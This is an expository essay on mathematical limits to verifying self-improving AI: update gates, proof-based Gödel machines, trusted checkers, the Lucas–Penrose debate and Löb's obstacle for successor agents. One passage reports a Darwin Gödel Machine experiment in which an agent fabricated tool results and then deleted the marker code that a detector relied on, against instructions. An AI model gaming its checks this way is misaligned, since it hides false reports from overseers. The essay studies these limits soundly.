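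By Theorem 2, no searcher that always halts is sound and weakly complete for all lists. The proof uses a list whose first entry is a program *q* and whose other entries are all *p*. On input 0, *q* runs the searcher on this list, then outputs 0 if the searcher picks *q* and 1 if it doesn't. If the searcher picks *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is not an improvement. If it doesn't pick *q*, then *q* scores 1, so the list does contain an improvement. In that case the searcher has returned either "none found", which is wrong, or *p*, which is not an improvement on itself.

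A shorter proof of this result uses Rice's theorem and no new self-reference. Moser and colleagues present the result as a step beyond Rice's theorem, which is not stated in terms of searching. The shorter proof puts any program *q* at the head of a list that otherwise contains only *p*. A sound and weakly complete searcher must return *q* if *q* outputs 1 on input 0, and "none found" if it doesn't. Searching this list is as hard as judging *q*, because *q* is the only candidate in doubt. Such a searcher would decide, for every program, whether it outputs 1 on input 0, which Rice's theorem rules out.

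### Coin flips, secrecy and memory

Real gates differ from *V* in several ways, and Moser and colleagues check whether the differences help.

Suppose the gate flips coins and only has to accept each improvement with probability at least 2/3 and anything else with probability at most 1/3. Because the gate halts whatever the coins show, it has only finitely many possible runs on a given pair of programs. An ordinary program can go through them all and compute the probability that the gate accepts. For example, if the gate flips three coins and accepts in six of the eight cases, that probability is 3/4. A new gate could compute this probability and accept whenever it is at least 1/2. The new gate would use no coins and never err, which contradicts Theorem 1.

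Random answers helped the reflective oracles in the first section because those oracles could answer yes or no with probability one half each. A gate that may err at most a third of the time cannot do this, because it would be wrong half the time.

Keeping the gate's code secret stops a proposer from following the proof's recipe, which builds *q* from that code. The bad candidate still exists, so the gate still isn't right about every update. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, since a proposer can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions or from leaked reviewer comments. But a company cares about the updates it will actually receive, and a proposer that knows nothing about the gate may never produce a bad one. Moser and colleagues fairly call secrecy a defence against a particular attacker.

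A gate with memory may respond differently each time, but in any given state it behaves like a gate without memory, so Theorem 1 supplies a candidate that defeats it in that state. Dividing the work among several AIs doesn't help either, because a single program can simulate a proposer, a reviewer and the messages between them.

The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't a computable procedure as the model defines one. Human judgement could therefore do better than an automatic check, but the theorems don't show that it would.

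### A time limit and a finite list

The guarantee holds again if the gate checks only what a program does within a fixed number of steps. Let the bounded score *J*_*T*(*p*) be 1 if *p* outputs 1 on input 0 within *T* steps, and 0 otherwise. The searcher in Theorem 3 examines only the first *B* proposals and skips any that take too long to generate. It simulates each of the others for up to *T* steps and returns the first whose bounded score is higher than the current agent's. The search always halts, and any program it returns raises the bounded score. If all *B* proposals are generated in time and at least one raises the score, the search returns one that does. Moser and colleagues formalised all three theorems in the proof checker Lean.

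The program *q* from Theorem 2 is now harmless. As the first section explained, a candidate that runs the gate inside itself can't finish within *T* steps, so *q* gets a bounded score of 0. The searcher therefore returns "none found", which is correct for the bounded score. But *q* eventually outputs 1 if it keeps running, so the searcher has missed an improvement by the true score.

The gate may calculate new limits for each agent, as long as it fixes them before testing. The method also works for agents that interact with an environment, if the environment has finitely many possible observations and computable probabilities, and the test has a fixed number of rounds. The calculation is then finite but can be enormous. With ten possible observations per round and twenty rounds, there are up to 10²⁰ sequences of observations to evaluate.

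### Accepted updates can make an agent worse

A guarantee about the bounded score does not hold for the true score, even when the gate works perfectly. To show this, Moser and colleagues use an example in which the true score is the number of tasks an agent eventually solves and the bounded score is the number it solves within *T* steps.

In an example with six tasks, the agent initially solves all of them but always idles for more than *T* steps first. Each update makes it fast at one task and makes it fail another.

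| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| *p*₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| *p*₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *p*₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The bounded score rises in every round, so the gate accepts all three updates, but by the end the agent solves half as many tasks as it did at the start. None of these programs runs the gate or refers to itself. A time limit blocks the diagonal argument but does not prevent this drift.

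Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the lost tasks. That works if the longer limit exceeds the agent's delay. They leave open how fast drift can grow when the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

In this model the damage is limited, because any task an agent solves in time also counts toward its true score. The true score therefore can't fall below the bounded score, which rises with every accepted update. Real tests don't guarantee such a minimum, because an agent can pass a test without doing the task.

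### Accepting only updates that come with a proof

The first section also mentioned a gate that accepts an update only with a proof that it improves the true score. This gate is incomplete because it rejects any improvement that comes without a proof.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent designed on this principle. A Gödel machine starts with a program that has one part for dealing with the outside world and another for searching for proofs. The axioms describe the hardware, what is known about the environment, the starting program itself, and a utility function that defines the machine's goal. The machine searches until it finds a rewrite and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. It then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

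An unchanged program would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later, so a valid proof must show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal in this sense, provided the axioms are consistent. The proof doesn't have to calculate the utility of either choice. It might show only that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the short time needed to install the change. A later section covers the harder problem of whether an agent can prove that a successor relying on the same axioms is safe.

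Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. He adds that people could not do much without a proof either, but people often adopt unproved improvements after trying them out.

Moser and colleagues use their simple score to prove that the gate misses infinitely many improvements. With this score, *q* improves on *p* if *q* outputs 1 on input 0 and *p* never does. No finite run can confirm that *p* never does, and no program can list every pair (*p*, *q*) in which *q* improves on *p*. But a program can go through every possible proof and list all the pairs that the gate would accept. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, we could add those to the program's output, and it would then list every improvement, which is impossible.

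For this score, though, the check misses improvements only because of uncertainty about the current agent *p*. If we have proved that *p* scores 0, then for any candidate *q* that improves on *p*, the record of *q* running and outputting 1 proves the improvement. With a more demanding score, such as one that requires an agent never to cause harm, it can also be impossible to prove that the candidate itself scores well.

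Missing infinitely many improvements still leaves infinitely many to accept. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, compares gates that prove safety with classifiers, which estimate it from features of the update. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the *n*th update if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts the update if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of all the δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk stays limited, and the sum of all the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the system never stops accepting updates. If safe and unsafe updates overlap in their features, every classifier satisfies

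TPRₙ ≤ *C* · δₙ^β,

where *C* and β are constants and β is less than 1. Suppose δₙ = 1/*n*² and β = 3/4. Then TPRₙ is at most *C*/*n*^1.5, and these terms add up to about 2.6*C* however long the system runs. So the classifier eventually stops accepting almost anything. The result doesn't hold for some schedules on which the risk shrinks more slowly, but even there classifiers do badly over any realistic period. In Scrivens's example of a million updates and a total risk budget of 1, a classifier accepts at most about 87 safe updates, and a proof-based gate accepts about 500,000.

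Scrivens's proof-based gate accepts a parameter change if it is too small to make the system unsafe. If the system is a distance *m* from unsafe behaviour, and a parameter change of size *d* shifts its behaviour by at most *L* · *d*, then every change smaller than *m*/*L* is safe. On the small language model GPT-2, with 147,456 adjustable parameters, the gate accepted 35 percent of safe updates, but its guarantee depended on an estimated value of *L*. With a proven value of *L*, the gate worked for up to 17,408 parameters. The comparison also counts accepted safe changes without measuring how much each one improves the system, so a gate can score very well by approving many trivial changes.

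### Testing instead of proof

The self-improving systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly replace proofs with tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice to prove most changes beneficial, and instead test each version of a coding agent on programming benchmarks. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, kept a rewrite only if it raised the agent's score on hidden data, and accepted 7 of 99 proposals in eight days. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, require statistical evidence of improvement and limit the risk of error over the whole series of updates.

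An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how such a gate can fail. Their agent sometimes claimed to have used a tool when it had not, and invented the results. They set the system to reduce these false reports, which they detected using markers that the agent's code inserted whenever it used a tool. One version reached a perfect score after two modifications. Against instructions, it had removed the code that inserted the markers, so the detector found no false reports even though the agent was still inventing results. This happened even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agent. They report that cheating was more frequent when the code was not hidden.

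The detector's weakness was that it depended on code the agent could edit. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent without this weakness. The agent may change any part of how it searches for mathematical proofs, but a fixed copy of Lean, outside the code it can change, checks every finished proof. This works because mathematics has a trustworthy checker for finished work, which most tasks lack.

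### Does a system have to stop changing to stay provably safe?

Gumbau Mezquita claims that no algorithm can certify lasting safety for a system that keeps changing. In the half of his paper on self-modification, a computable rule Φ turns every program into its next version, whose behaviour depends only on the current version's behaviour. He calls the rule disruptive if it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and if the program that never outputs anything is unsafe both before and after the rule is applied.

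By his Theorem 7, no procedure can decide, for a disruptive rule and every program, whether the program and its next version have the same status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. The proof is correct. Having the same status is a semantic property because Φ depends only on behaviour. The property is also non-trivial, since the silent program has it and at least one safe program lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies.

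According to Corollary 4, for any disruptive rule, no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even given that the current version is safe. Under the same corollary, an algorithm can certify lasting safety for such a rule only if the system's behaviour eventually stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita infers that only narrow AI can have such a certificate, because a general AI would keep changing.

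The corollary doesn't follow from Theorem 7. According to the corollary's one-line proof, an algorithm that predicted the next version's safety would decide the problem in the theorem. But the algorithm only has to be right about programs already known to be safe, while the theorem's problem covers all programs, including those whose current safety is unknown.

His own example of a disruptive rule illustrates the gap. In that example, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the next version of any program halts on no input except possibly 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always answers "unsafe" is always right about it. Theorem 7 still holds for this rule, but only because we can't always tell whether the current program is safe.

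A different rule refutes both claims. Let outputs be whole numbers from 0 upwards, and call a program safe if it halts on every input and never outputs 0. The next version of a program works like this:

> Run the current version on input 0. If the result is 7, output 0. Otherwise, run the current version on the given input and output the result plus 1.

This rule satisfies Gumbau Mezquita's conditions. The next version's behaviour depends only on the current version's. A program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and so is its next version, which waits forever for the result on input 0. The program that always outputs 7 is safe, but its next version always outputs 0 and is unsafe.

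The claim about the next step is false, because if we know that the current version is safe, we can tell whether the next one will be. We run the current version on input 0, which must finish because a safe program always halts. If the result is 7, the next version is unsafe. Otherwise, the next version adds 1 to every output, so it still halts on every input and never outputs 0.

A system that starts with the program that always outputs 8 moves on to programs that always output 9, then 10, then 11, and so on. A short proof by induction shows that no version ever outputs 7 or 0. The system is therefore provably safe even though its behaviour changes at every step, which refutes the claim about lasting safety. The same rule is dangerous from other starting points. A system that starts by always outputting 5 goes on to 6 and 7, and then to 0.

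The claim about the next step is true for some modification rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 1 on input 0, and the next version does on each input *n* what the current version does on *n* + 1. The next version is safe if and only if the current version outputs 1 on input 1, and the current version may run an arbitrary computation before it does so. Designers who want a guarantee therefore have to choose the modification rule as carefully as the starting program.

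Systems richer than a program that counts upwards can have the same property, so it would not be enough for Gumbau Mezquita to reply, correctly, that such a program isn't a general AI. In the previous section, a controller capped a valve at 50 percent whatever number an AI model sent it. That model could rewrite itself without restriction and the proof would cover every version, provided the model can't change the controller or reach the valve in another way. Gumbau Mezquita discusses protective monitors of this kind and correctly objects that they take away some capacity for self-improvement, since the system can't improve the controller. The system can still keep changing, although the guarantee covers only the valve.

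He also gives two warnings that don't depend on the corollary. First, a system that starts running its new version before the check has finished is unverified until then. A designer can prevent this by making the system wait. Second, if a check tests only finitely many inputs, every version in a series can pass while misbehaving on all the other inputs. This is the limit on black-box testing from the previous section. It doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the program's code, although he presents it as a diagonal argument that applies to every computable verifier, on the grounds that a verifier can inspect only finitely much behaviour.

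### The verdicts

| Argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No perfect gate or searcher (Moser and colleagues, Theorems 1 and 2) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | The theorems rule out being right about all updates or all lists. A time limit, or a demand for proofs, avoids them at a cost. |
| Proof-based gates miss improvements (Moser and colleagues) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | The gate can't accept every improvement, but it can accept infinitely many and never a bad one. |
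| Drift under a time limit (Moser and colleagues) | Not a self-reference argument | The gate measures something other than the true score. |
| Classifier gates run dry (Scrivens) | Not a self-reference argument | The limit is statistical and comes from the overlap between safe and unsafe updates. |
| Only unchanging systems are certifiable (Gumbau Mezquita) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | Theorem 7 rules out a procedure for all programs. Corollary 4 is false. |

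## Can a trusted AI match the people who trust it?

A gate that accepts only proved updates avoids errors by rejecting everything it can't settle. Other checkers avoid errors by answering "don't know". This is a minor drawback if people can't settle those cases either. But Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that anyone who trusts the checker can easily settle some of them.

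### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

The theorem covers any AI system, A, that receives a problem and either answers it or abstains. In the terms of the published version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (2026), no system has all three of these properties:

- *Accuracy.* A never gives a wrong answer, though it may abstain.
- *Trust.* People assume that A is accurate. Their grounds may be a proof, a record of tests, or both.
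- *Human-level reasoning.* Whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, A solves that problem with a probability above zero.

The 2025 version used "safety" to mean accuracy and "AGI" to mean human-level reasoning. These older names are misleading, because a system that gives correct instructions for making a poison counts as "safe". A system also isn't an "AGI" if people can solve even one problem that it can't, no matter how many problems it solves that they can't.

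### Where trust enters the proof

Suppose first that A always finishes, uses no random numbers, and has the task of telling whether programs halt. The proof uses a close relative of Contrary, the program from the first section:

> Run A on this program's own text. If A answers "halts", loop forever. Otherwise, stop.

As with Contrary, an accurate A can't answer "halts", so the program halts. "Does not halt" would therefore also be wrong, so A has to abstain, although we have just proved that the program halts.

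The proof assumes that A is accurate. Without that assumption, we have proved only that *if* A is accurate, the program halts, and A can prove this too. People who trust A accept that it is accurate, so they can conclude that the program halts.

In this simple case, though, nobody needs to trust A to know that the program halts. A always finishes, so anyone can run the program and watch it stop. The record of the run proves that the program halts, but A still can't give that answer. So an accurate system of this kind falls short of human-level reasoning whether or not anyone trusts it.

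Trust matters more in the general version of the proof, which also covers systems that use random numbers or sometimes run forever. The program now takes two inputs, a program P and a text T. It checks whether T is a complete, step-by-step record of A examining P and concluding that P halts on every input. This check always finishes because T is finite. If T is such a record, the program runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns the result with "Not" in front. Otherwise, it stops at once.

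If A is accurate, this program halts on every input, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always halts. But A can't reach that conclusion about the program itself. If it did, and T₀ were the record, the program given its own text and T₀ as inputs would start a copy of itself on the same inputs, which would start another copy, and so on forever, so A's conclusion would be wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan's lemma omits the condition that A is accurate. Without that condition the lemma is false, since a system that approves every program approves this one. The theorem is unaffected because it assumes accuracy.

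Running this program can't confirm that it always halts, because it has infinitely many inputs. The short proof assumes A is right about every program it approves, so a person who doubts A can't use the proof.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning by treating each state of a running program as a position and each step of the computation as a move, so reaching the goal means halting. They also extend it to other semantic properties, such as never entering a harmful state. If a checker always finishes and does nothing harmful itself, people who trust it can certify at least one harmless program that it can't.

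### A short proof and a long computation

Earlier sections showed that a time limit protects a checker from programs like Contrary. Panigrahy and Sharan's time-bounded theorem gives the cost of that protection. The question is now whether a program halts within *T* steps, and the program is:

> Run A on the question of whether this program halts within *T* steps. If A answers "no", stop. Otherwise, loop forever.

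If A is accurate, the program does not halt within *T* steps, because it can halt only after A answers "no", and an accurate A answers "no" only when that is true. This proof has the same length whether *T* is a thousand or a trillion.

A can't use the proof to answer early. If A answers "no" after *T*′ steps, the program halts at step *T*′ + *c*, where *c* is fixed. If that is no later than step *T*, the program has halted within the limit and A was wrong. A must therefore abstain if it runs for less than about *T* − *c* steps. With *T* = 10¹² and *c* = 50, A would need almost a trillion steps to answer a question that a person who trusts A can settle in a few lines.

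If A takes longer than that, it can correctly answer "no", because the limit passes before the program can stop. Even if A contained the human proof, acting on it early would make the conclusion false, so A's difficulty is not a lack of insight. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* proves a similar bound for checkers of time-limited programs. Any checker that is always correct must use nearly the whole time limit on some program.

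### Calibrated answers

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that only has to be calibrated. If A answers "halts" with probability *p* above zero, the program's true chance of halting must be within 0.25 of *p*. The same rule applies to the answer "does not halt", and A may still abstain.

For any calibrated system A that always finishes, there is a program that runs A on the program's own text many times and compares how often A answers "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. The program loops forever if "halts" appears more likely than heads, and stops if it appears less likely. Unless A answers "halts" with probability exactly one half, the comparison is right with probability at least 0.99.

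| Probability *p* that A answers "halts" | Program's chance of halting | Chance that calibration requires |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | at most 0.01 | above 0.25 |
| exactly 0.5 | at most 0.1 | from 0.25 to 0.75 |
| between 0 and 0.5 | at least 0.99 | below 0.75 |
| 0 | at least 0.99 | no requirement |

Only the last row is consistent with calibration, so A never answers "halts" about a program that halts with probability at least 0.99. Random answers help with reflective oracles but not here, because the program can sample A any number of times, which makes its chance of halting jump when A's chance of answering "halts" crosses one half.

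According to the theorem, A abstains on this program with probability 1, but the proof establishes slightly less. A could answer "does not halt" with probability 0.2, abstain otherwise, and still count as calibrated, because the true chance of not halting is at most 0.01, which is within 0.25 of 0.2.

### Lucas's argument about minds and machines

Panigrahy and Sharan's proof resembles an older argument about human minds. *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) argued that Gödel's theorem shows the mind is not a machine. A machine that proves statements of arithmetic follows fixed rules, so it corresponds to a formal system. For any such system, Gödel constructed a statement that amounts to "this statement is unprovable in the system". If the system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove this statement, so the statement is true. Lucas concluded that we can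 see a truth the machine can't prove, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that we know only that the statement is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect first read in 1990, replied that anyone who proposes a machine as a model of the mind has to vouch for its consistency, because an inconsistent machine would assert anything. The mind can then accept the machine's consistency "on the word of the mechanist". This is very close to Panigrahy and Sharan's notion of trust. Rucker (2020) sets out a similar argument, in which a person who sees that a humanlike machine is truthful soon knows something the machine can't prove, but he considers Putnam's objection the best one and Lucas's answer unconvincing.

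Panigrahy and Sharan avoid Putnam's objection because their theorem states the assumption explicitly. They also claim less than Lucas, who argued that people can do something no machine can. A second AI that assumed A's accuracy could produce the same proof, so the theorem separates A from anyone outside A who trusts it, whether human or machine.

Another objection to Lucas, from the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, is weaker against Panigrahy and Sharan. Benacerraf argued that if the mind is a machine, its program may be too complicated for anyone to construct the corresponding Gödel statement. The engineers who build an AI have its code, and they only need to be able to run the AI to write the first program above.

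The physicist Roger Penrose tried to make the argument without relying on anyone else's word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* summarises his 1994 version. Suppose a formal system F captures all of Penrose's reasoning. He knows his reasoning is sound, so he knows that F is sound, and that it remains sound if he adds the statement "I am F". He can then see that the Gödel statement of the enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system can't prove that statement, even though by assumption it captures everything he can work out.

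The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the weak step is Penrose's claim to know that he is sound, and argued that this claim leads to a contradiction. The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave a historical reason to doubt that claim: a false proof of the four-colour theorem, published in 1879, stood until 1890. Krajewski (2020) accepts that we can't prove our own consistency, as a consequence of Gödel's theorems.

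### The same construction against people

In a 1962 reply to Lucas, also titled *Minds, Machines and Godel*, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it, but if he doesn't, he leaves out a truth that everyone else can assert.

We can adapt Panigrahy and Sharan's program to test a person. Suppose the program displays its own text to Alice and gives her an hour to say whether it will halt. It loops forever if she types "yes" and otherwise halts when the hour is over. Alice never types a false answer, and her colleague Bob trusts her. Bob can prove that the program will halt, because it would loop only if Alice typed "yes", which would be false. Alice can follow every line of Bob's proof, but she can't type the answer without making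 it false. By Panigrahy and Sharan's definitions, Alice is accurate and trusted and therefore falls short of human-level reasoning, although she may be a better mathematician than Bob.

Alice could still tell Bob the answer in the corridor, where the program can't read it. Similarly, let A be a language model with a fixed prompt and B the same model with the added instruction "assume that system A is accurate". The program runs A, so B can answer correctly without changing what the program does. The people who trust A therefore don't need any reasoning ability that the model lacks.

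*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) considers an AI that always answers and treats differently worded versions of a problem alike. Even in basic arithmetic, such an AI gives wrong answers infinitely often. An AI whose answers depend on the wording can be right about the same set of problems, but it is inconsistent. To avoid this trade-off, the paper recommends letting an AI say "I don't know".

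People can also reach a paradox when they reason about their own knowledge. Schwarz, in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, discusses a mathematical sentence that is true exactly when a given person doesn't know it. If she knew it, it would be true, so she wouldn't know it. Therefore she doesn't know it, and the sentence is true. But she can follow this proof herself, and then she seems to know the sentence. The argument doesn't assume that her mind is a machine. Schwarz concludes that Lucas relied on assumptions about our own knowledge that already lead to paradox.

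### Adding the missing assumption

An engineer could build a new system, A′, that contains A and the assumption that A is accurate. A′ can prove that the program written against A halts. Panigrahy and Sharan reply that this "only pushes the problem one step further", because somebody can write a new program that runs A′.

A cannot adopt the assumption about itself either, because it would then prove that the program written against it halts, answer "halts", and be wrong. The next section covers the general obstacle for agents that rely on proofs.

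Lucas had considered a machine that keeps adding Gödel statements by a fixed rule. It can add infinitely many, but the machine with the rule built in has another Gödel statement that isn't among them. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that a person might eventually fail too. The process can continue past one infinite list to the next, and no program can name all of its stages. A person might also run out of ways to describe the next stage. Lucas answered that the person only has to go one step beyond the latest machine.

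Each new system can solve problems that the earlier ones could not. Turing made a similar point in 1950, when he wrote that there is "no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Lucas replied that he needs only one failure to show that a mind differs from any given machine. In alignment, Turing's point matters more, because developers who need a particular answer can get it from a second system.

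### What this means for alignment

Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results are worst-case and that an accurate, trusted system could solve a vast number of interesting problems. They think the limits are still worth knowing, as with Gödel's and Turing's theorems. They also suggest, more speculatively, that problems involving calls to the system itself may become plausible as systems become more general.

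Calling A doesn't by itself cause the failure. A program that runs A to translate a menu, then prints the translation and stops, is easy to verify if A always finishes. An attacker could write a program that reverses A's answer about it, but this would only make an accurate checker abstain. A cautious company would then block the program or ask someone else to examine it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* reports simulations with 2.2 million random programs, in which the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical".

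The theorem does rule out a code checker that never errs, that everyone accepts as never erring, and that certifies every harmless program a company's engineers can certify. The company can still offer a checker that never errs and leaves a few programs about the checker itself to the engineers or to a second checker. The verification proposals in the earlier sections need only this, because they require a proof about one design or let the checker reject what it can't settle.

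### The verdicts

| Argument | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning (Panigrahy and Sharan) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | It rules out a system that solves everything people can prove and never errs. A useful system can abstain on programs that reverse its answers. |
| Time-bounded and calibrated versions (Panigrahy and Sharan) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | Extra time or tolerance for error doesn't remove every failure, but each failure needs a program written against the system. |
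| Minds are not machines (Lucas, Penrose) | Goes through only against a universal or exact version | A consistent machine can't prove everything that follows from assuming its consistency. This doesn't show that human minds are not machines. |

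## Can an agent prove that its successor is safe?

Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe, and it is considering building a faster agent that follows the same rule. Anyone who trusts the proof system can see that the faster agent will be safe, because it will do only what it has proved safe. The first agent can't reach this conclusion, although the argument is only two lines long. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) calls this the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The previous section described a special case, in which an AI system could not assume that it was accurate.

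### Proofs about proofs

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for which a program can check whether a given text is a proof. Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. We can code texts as numbers, so "there is a proof of X in T" is a statement about numbers that we can write in the language of T, usually abbreviated □X. Three facts about □ are enough for what follows.

1. If T proves X, then T also proves □X. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and T can reproduce any finite calculation.
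2. T proves that if □(X → Y) and □X, then □Y. Joining the two proofs and adding one step gives a proof of Y.
3. T proves that □X implies □□X. The reasoning behind the first fact is itself arithmetic, and T can carry it out.

The list doesn't include □X → X, "if T proves X, then X is true". The self-trust schema is the family of these statements, one for every X. We accept all of them for any system we rely on, but T can't prove them all.

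Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that if T is consistent, T can't prove that it is consistent. So a consistent T can't prove "if T proves X, then X" when X is "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, that statement amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which is the claim that T is consistent.

### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if a theory T proves □X → X, where □X means "X is provable in T", then T proves X. So T can prove that X is true if provable in T only when T already proves X.

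The proof resembles a well-known trick with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, and since we supposed it is true, Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

Löb replaced "true" with "provable in T", which turns the trick into legitimate arithmetic. The method that lets a program contain its own text also gives a statement L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then X". Now assume that T proves □X → X. Then the following argument can be made within T.

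1. Suppose □L. Since L is equivalent to □L → X, there is also a proof of □L → X.
2. By the third fact, there is a proof of □L as well.
3. By the second fact, these two proofs combine into a proof of X. So □L implies □X.
4. By assumption, □X implies X. So □L implies X.
5. That is what L states, so L holds.

The five steps are a proof of L in T, so T proves □L by the first fact. Together with step 4, this gives X.

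Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. If T proved its own consistency, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and then, by Löb's theorem, 0 = 1.

### The gap in the parent's argument

The parent agent reads the successor's code and proves that, for every action *a*, the successor takes *a* only if □Safe(*a*). To approve the successor, it must show that every action the successor takes is in fact safe. The missing step is

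□Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*), for every action *a*.

If T could prove, for every action *a*, that *a* is safe if T proves Safe(*a*), then by Löb's theorem T would prove Safe(*a*) for every *a*, including opening the floodgates of a dam. So T can't prove this if it proves only true statements.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) reaches a similarly absurd result in a model with expected utilities. Each agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and takes a different action only if it has proved that action to be at least as good. Designers who believe T's theorems can see that such an agent never does worse than its fallback. If T could prove this about a successor that uses T, it would also prove that the successor's fallback is the worst action available in every situation.

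A parent that could predict each of its successor's actions and prove them safe one by one would avoid the gap, but it would have little reason to build the successor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on "Vingean reflection" (named after the novelist Vernor Vinge), which is reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. Such reasoning has to cover whatever the successor might do, without predicting each action.

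Rice's theorem is irrelevant here because a slightly stronger system proves the successor safe in a few lines. The successor is therefore not one of the programs that are safe but have no proof of safety.

The obstacle also affects an agent that doesn't plan to change its code, because leaving the code alone amounts to choosing its future self as its successor. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report on a MIRI workshop, notes that most proof-based agents with a strict safety requirement would want to destroy themselves, because they can't prove that they will be safe in the future.

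Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only with a proof that the rewrite is an improvement, has the same problem. Fallenstein and Soares argue that it can't prove the consistency of a new version that uses the same axioms. It also has difficulty proving that any rewrite is better than staying as it is, because it can't prove that its current axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, the machine could accept a proof of anything, and by luck it might adopt the best possible policy, which no rewrite would beat.

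### Successors with weaker systems

The simplest workaround is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ together with the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor this way.

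We can define a system above all the numbered ones, but starting there doesn't help. An agent that uses it must give its successor a particular numbered system, perhaps T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀, and the number falls with each successor after that.

At each step down, the successor's weaker system also can't prove some theorems that its parent's system can. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new branches according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually, however badly he plays. Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, can prove this for each particular height of hydra, but it can't prove the single statement that covers all heights. The next system up can, because it includes the assumption that those proofs are correct.

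### Successors without end

We can't avoid the countdown with an infinite list of systems in which each has an axiom that whatever the next one proves is true. Suppose T₀ has this axiom about T₁, T₁ has it about T₂, and so on. Raising every index by one turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ can therefore prove that whatever T₀ proves is true, so by Löb's theorem T₀ is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a repair by Herreshoff, known as Marcello's waterfall. System Tₙ now assumes that Tₙ₊₁ is sound unless the number *n* encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Checking this for any given *n* is a finite calculation, so each agent can approve the next. But raising every index by one is allowed only if no *n* encodes such a proof. That would mean set theory is consistent, which these systems are too weak to prove.

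The waterfall never runs out, but it leads the agent to believe that set theory is inconsistent, which almost every mathematician thinks is false. T₀ proves that if the condition held for every *n*, T₀ would be inconsistent. T₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some *n*, which would mean that set theory is inconsistent.

A later construction by Fallenstein avoids the false belief by using an infinite list of systems that prove only true statements, in which each system proves that the next is reliable. As Fallenstein and Soares explain, this guarantee covers only statements of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where a program can check each individual case. If the environment is computable, a program can check "Up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world" for each ℓ. An agent can therefore approve an endless series of successors that will never do a certain harmful thing, but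 it can't use this method to confirm that they will eventually achieve a goal.

In both constructions, each agent must hand over control to a successor with a different system. An agent still can't trust an exact copy of itself, so it would want to rewrite itself every time it examined its own code.

### The button that nobody presses

A goal with no deadline causes trouble even if we ignore Löb's theorem and let the agent trust itself. In an example from Fallenstein and Soares, an agent's goal is for a certain button to be pressed, no matter when. Every second, the agent can press the button or leave everything as it is, including its own code.

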